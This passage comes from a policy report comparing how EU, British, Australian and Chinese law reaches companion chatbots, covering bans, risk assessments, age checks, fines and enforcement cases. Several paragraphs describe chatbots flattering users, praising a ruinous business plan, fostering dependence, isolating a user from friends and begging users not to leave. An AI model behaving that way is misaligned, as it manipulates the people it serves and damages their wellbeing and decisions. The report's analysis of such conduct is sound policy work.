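The other ban forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even without a manipulative technique. A regulator must again show that the practice distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A child clearly qualifies as vulnerable, and a person with a long-term mental illness probably does too. Loneliness is not on the list, so a healthy widower who talks to a chatbot all evening may not be protected. No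 chatbot company is publicly known to have been fined under either ban.

The Act requires little of companion chatbots before release. Makers of high-risk systems must carry out a formal assessment before sale, but most companion chatbots fall outside that category. Since August 2, 2026, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and giving existing systems more time to mark AI-generated content, but it did not propose delaying this disclosure rule. The American experiments with labels suggest that such a notice is unlikely to weaken the effect of flattery on users.

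Developers of the most capable models have heavier duties. They must test the models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Incident reporting is the Act's main way of dealing with faults that appear only after release. A voluntary code that explains these duties lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, but defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that slowly isolates one user from her friends does not fit that definition well.

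### Other European laws that reach chatbots

The Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry other people's content. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A designated service must assess its risks each year, including harm to users' mental well-being. It must also reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and assess the risks of any important new function before releasing it. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

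These duties suit engagement-driven chatbots better than the AI Act's bans, because they apply without proof that a particular decision went wrong. But it is uncertain how far the law covers a chatbot that writes its own replies. If a chatbot is built into a large social network, the network's risk assessment must cover it. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok, though that case mainly concerns sexualised images. ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025 by OpenAI's count, far above the threshold. But if the Commission treats search as separate from the rest of ChatGPT, the law may not cover the conversations in which people confide in it. Replika is even harder to fit into the law, because it has no search engine and mostly offers private conversation.

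Europe has acted against Replika under privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the app's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Replika removed erotic role-play the same month. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for using people's data without a valid legal basis, giving them inadequate information and not checking their ages. The case shows that a regulator can act quickly against a foreign companion app without proving that it harmed anyone. But a company could fix all three violations without stopping its chatbot from begging users not to leave.

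A revised EU directive will make it easier for injured Europeans to sue. It applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. They may also presume that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help a family that has only the chat records, although each member state must first write the directive into its own law.

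### Britain's gap for private conversations

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot service only if it lets users share chatbots or AI-generated content with each other, searches several websites or databases, or provides pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, set out these conditions in an open letter in November 2024. The Act probably covers Character.AI, where users publish personas for others, and ChatGPT when it searches the web. It does not cover an app on which one person talks to one chatbot, with no search, sharing or pornography.

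Lawmakers wrote the Act for social media, where harm usually comes from other users, so it imposes the fewest duties on the most private companion apps.

Covered services must assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must repeat the assessment before significantly changing their design. This could include a major new version of a model, but the company judges the result itself and needs no permission to release it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service.

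In February 2026 the British government said it would close the gap by making all chatbot providers follow the rules on illegal content. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill was a power for ministers to change the Online Safety Act through regulations, so one-to-one chatbots gain duties only once such regulations apply to them. Even then, the change would do little about flattery, because telling someone that a ruinous business plan is brilliant is legal, unlike encouraging suicide.

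Ofcom's best-known chatbot case also concerns Grok. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating whether X had protected people in Britain from sexualised images made with the chatbot. Ofcom could investigate because users share content on X. The case will reveal little about how Ofcom would handle a companion app that fosters dependence.

The advantage of Britain's approach is that a regulator can recognise encouragement of self-harm in a single saved conversation, whereas it takes months to establish that a user has become dependent on a chatbot. But if a company tests only for forbidden content, its chatbot can pass and still draw users away from their families.

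### Australia's age checks

Australia's industry codes explicitly cover companion chatbots. Industry groups draft the codes, which become binding when the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers them. The Commissioner registered six in September 2025, and the duties for companion chatbots began on March 9, 2026. Providers must keep children from sexually explicit conversations and from material about suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and extreme violence. If a chatbot can produce such material, its provider must generally check users' ages first, and having them tap a button that says "I am 18" is not enough.

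If a company breaks a code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply. If it doesn't, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The Commissioner can also demand information. In October 2025 she sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protect children. A company that ignores such a notice faces penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

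Those notices help the regulator learn about failures that tests missed, because it can ask several companies what happened in real conversations and compare their answers. The codes do less. An age check keeps a 15-year-old girl out of a sexual conversation, however rarely the chatbot would have started one, but it does not stop the chatbot from politely telling her that only it understands her. An adult who passes the check gets no protection from becoming dependent on the chatbot.

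Australia's approach also reduces privacy, since adults must prove their age to have some lawful conversations. In November 2024 the government promised a more general "digital duty of care", which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. If the duty covered chatbots, it could apply to manipulative design as well as content.

### Where the four approaches differ

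| | China | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of sustained emotional interaction, and app stores | Developers and operators of AI systems, and large platforms | Services with user sharing, search or pornography | Online services, with specific duties for companion chatbots |
| Before release | Safety assessment, sent to the regulator | For most companions, only a notice that they are AI | The company's own risk assessment | Risk assessment, and age checks where needed |
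| After release | Monitoring, crisis intervention, yearly review | Investigations, and incident reports for the most capable models | Investigations | Information notices and orders to comply |
| Highest fine | 200,000 yuan | €35 million or 7% of turnover under the AI Act | £18 million or 10% of revenue | A$49.5 million |
| Action so far | Apps withdrawn, personas removed | €5 million privacy fine for Replika's maker | Investigation involving Grok | Notices to four companion companies |

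China is the only one of the four that requires companion apps to send a regulator a safety report at launch, which can stop common faults before they hurt anyone. For rare faults, the regulator's speed in responding matters more, and Chinese officials can act quickly because they can suspend a service without first going to court. The same power explains why companies deleted millions of users' companions at short notice and why they will avoid subjects the government dislikes. European companies face much larger fines but far less risk of sudden closure, and they have more time to dispute a case while the chatbot keeps running.

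Rules that protect only minors leave out most users, but extending them to adults means monitoring adults too. China requires companies to detect dependence in every adult who uses an AI companion. The EU avoids requiring such monitoring by banning certain effects and letting companies decide how to prevent them. In November 2025 the European Parliament also called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding resolution.

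The restaurant plan shows the difference between rules on content and rules on design. If the man is 45 and the chatbot's praise contains no illegal statement, British and Australian online safety law gives him no protection. The EU's ban on manipulation might, if a regulator could prove that the chatbot manipulated him and that this affected his decision. China's ban on excessively catering to users comes closest to his case, if he was using a companion chatbot rather than a work assistant. But the same broad wording that could protect him also lets officials decide, without a measurable standard, how agreeable a chatbot may be.
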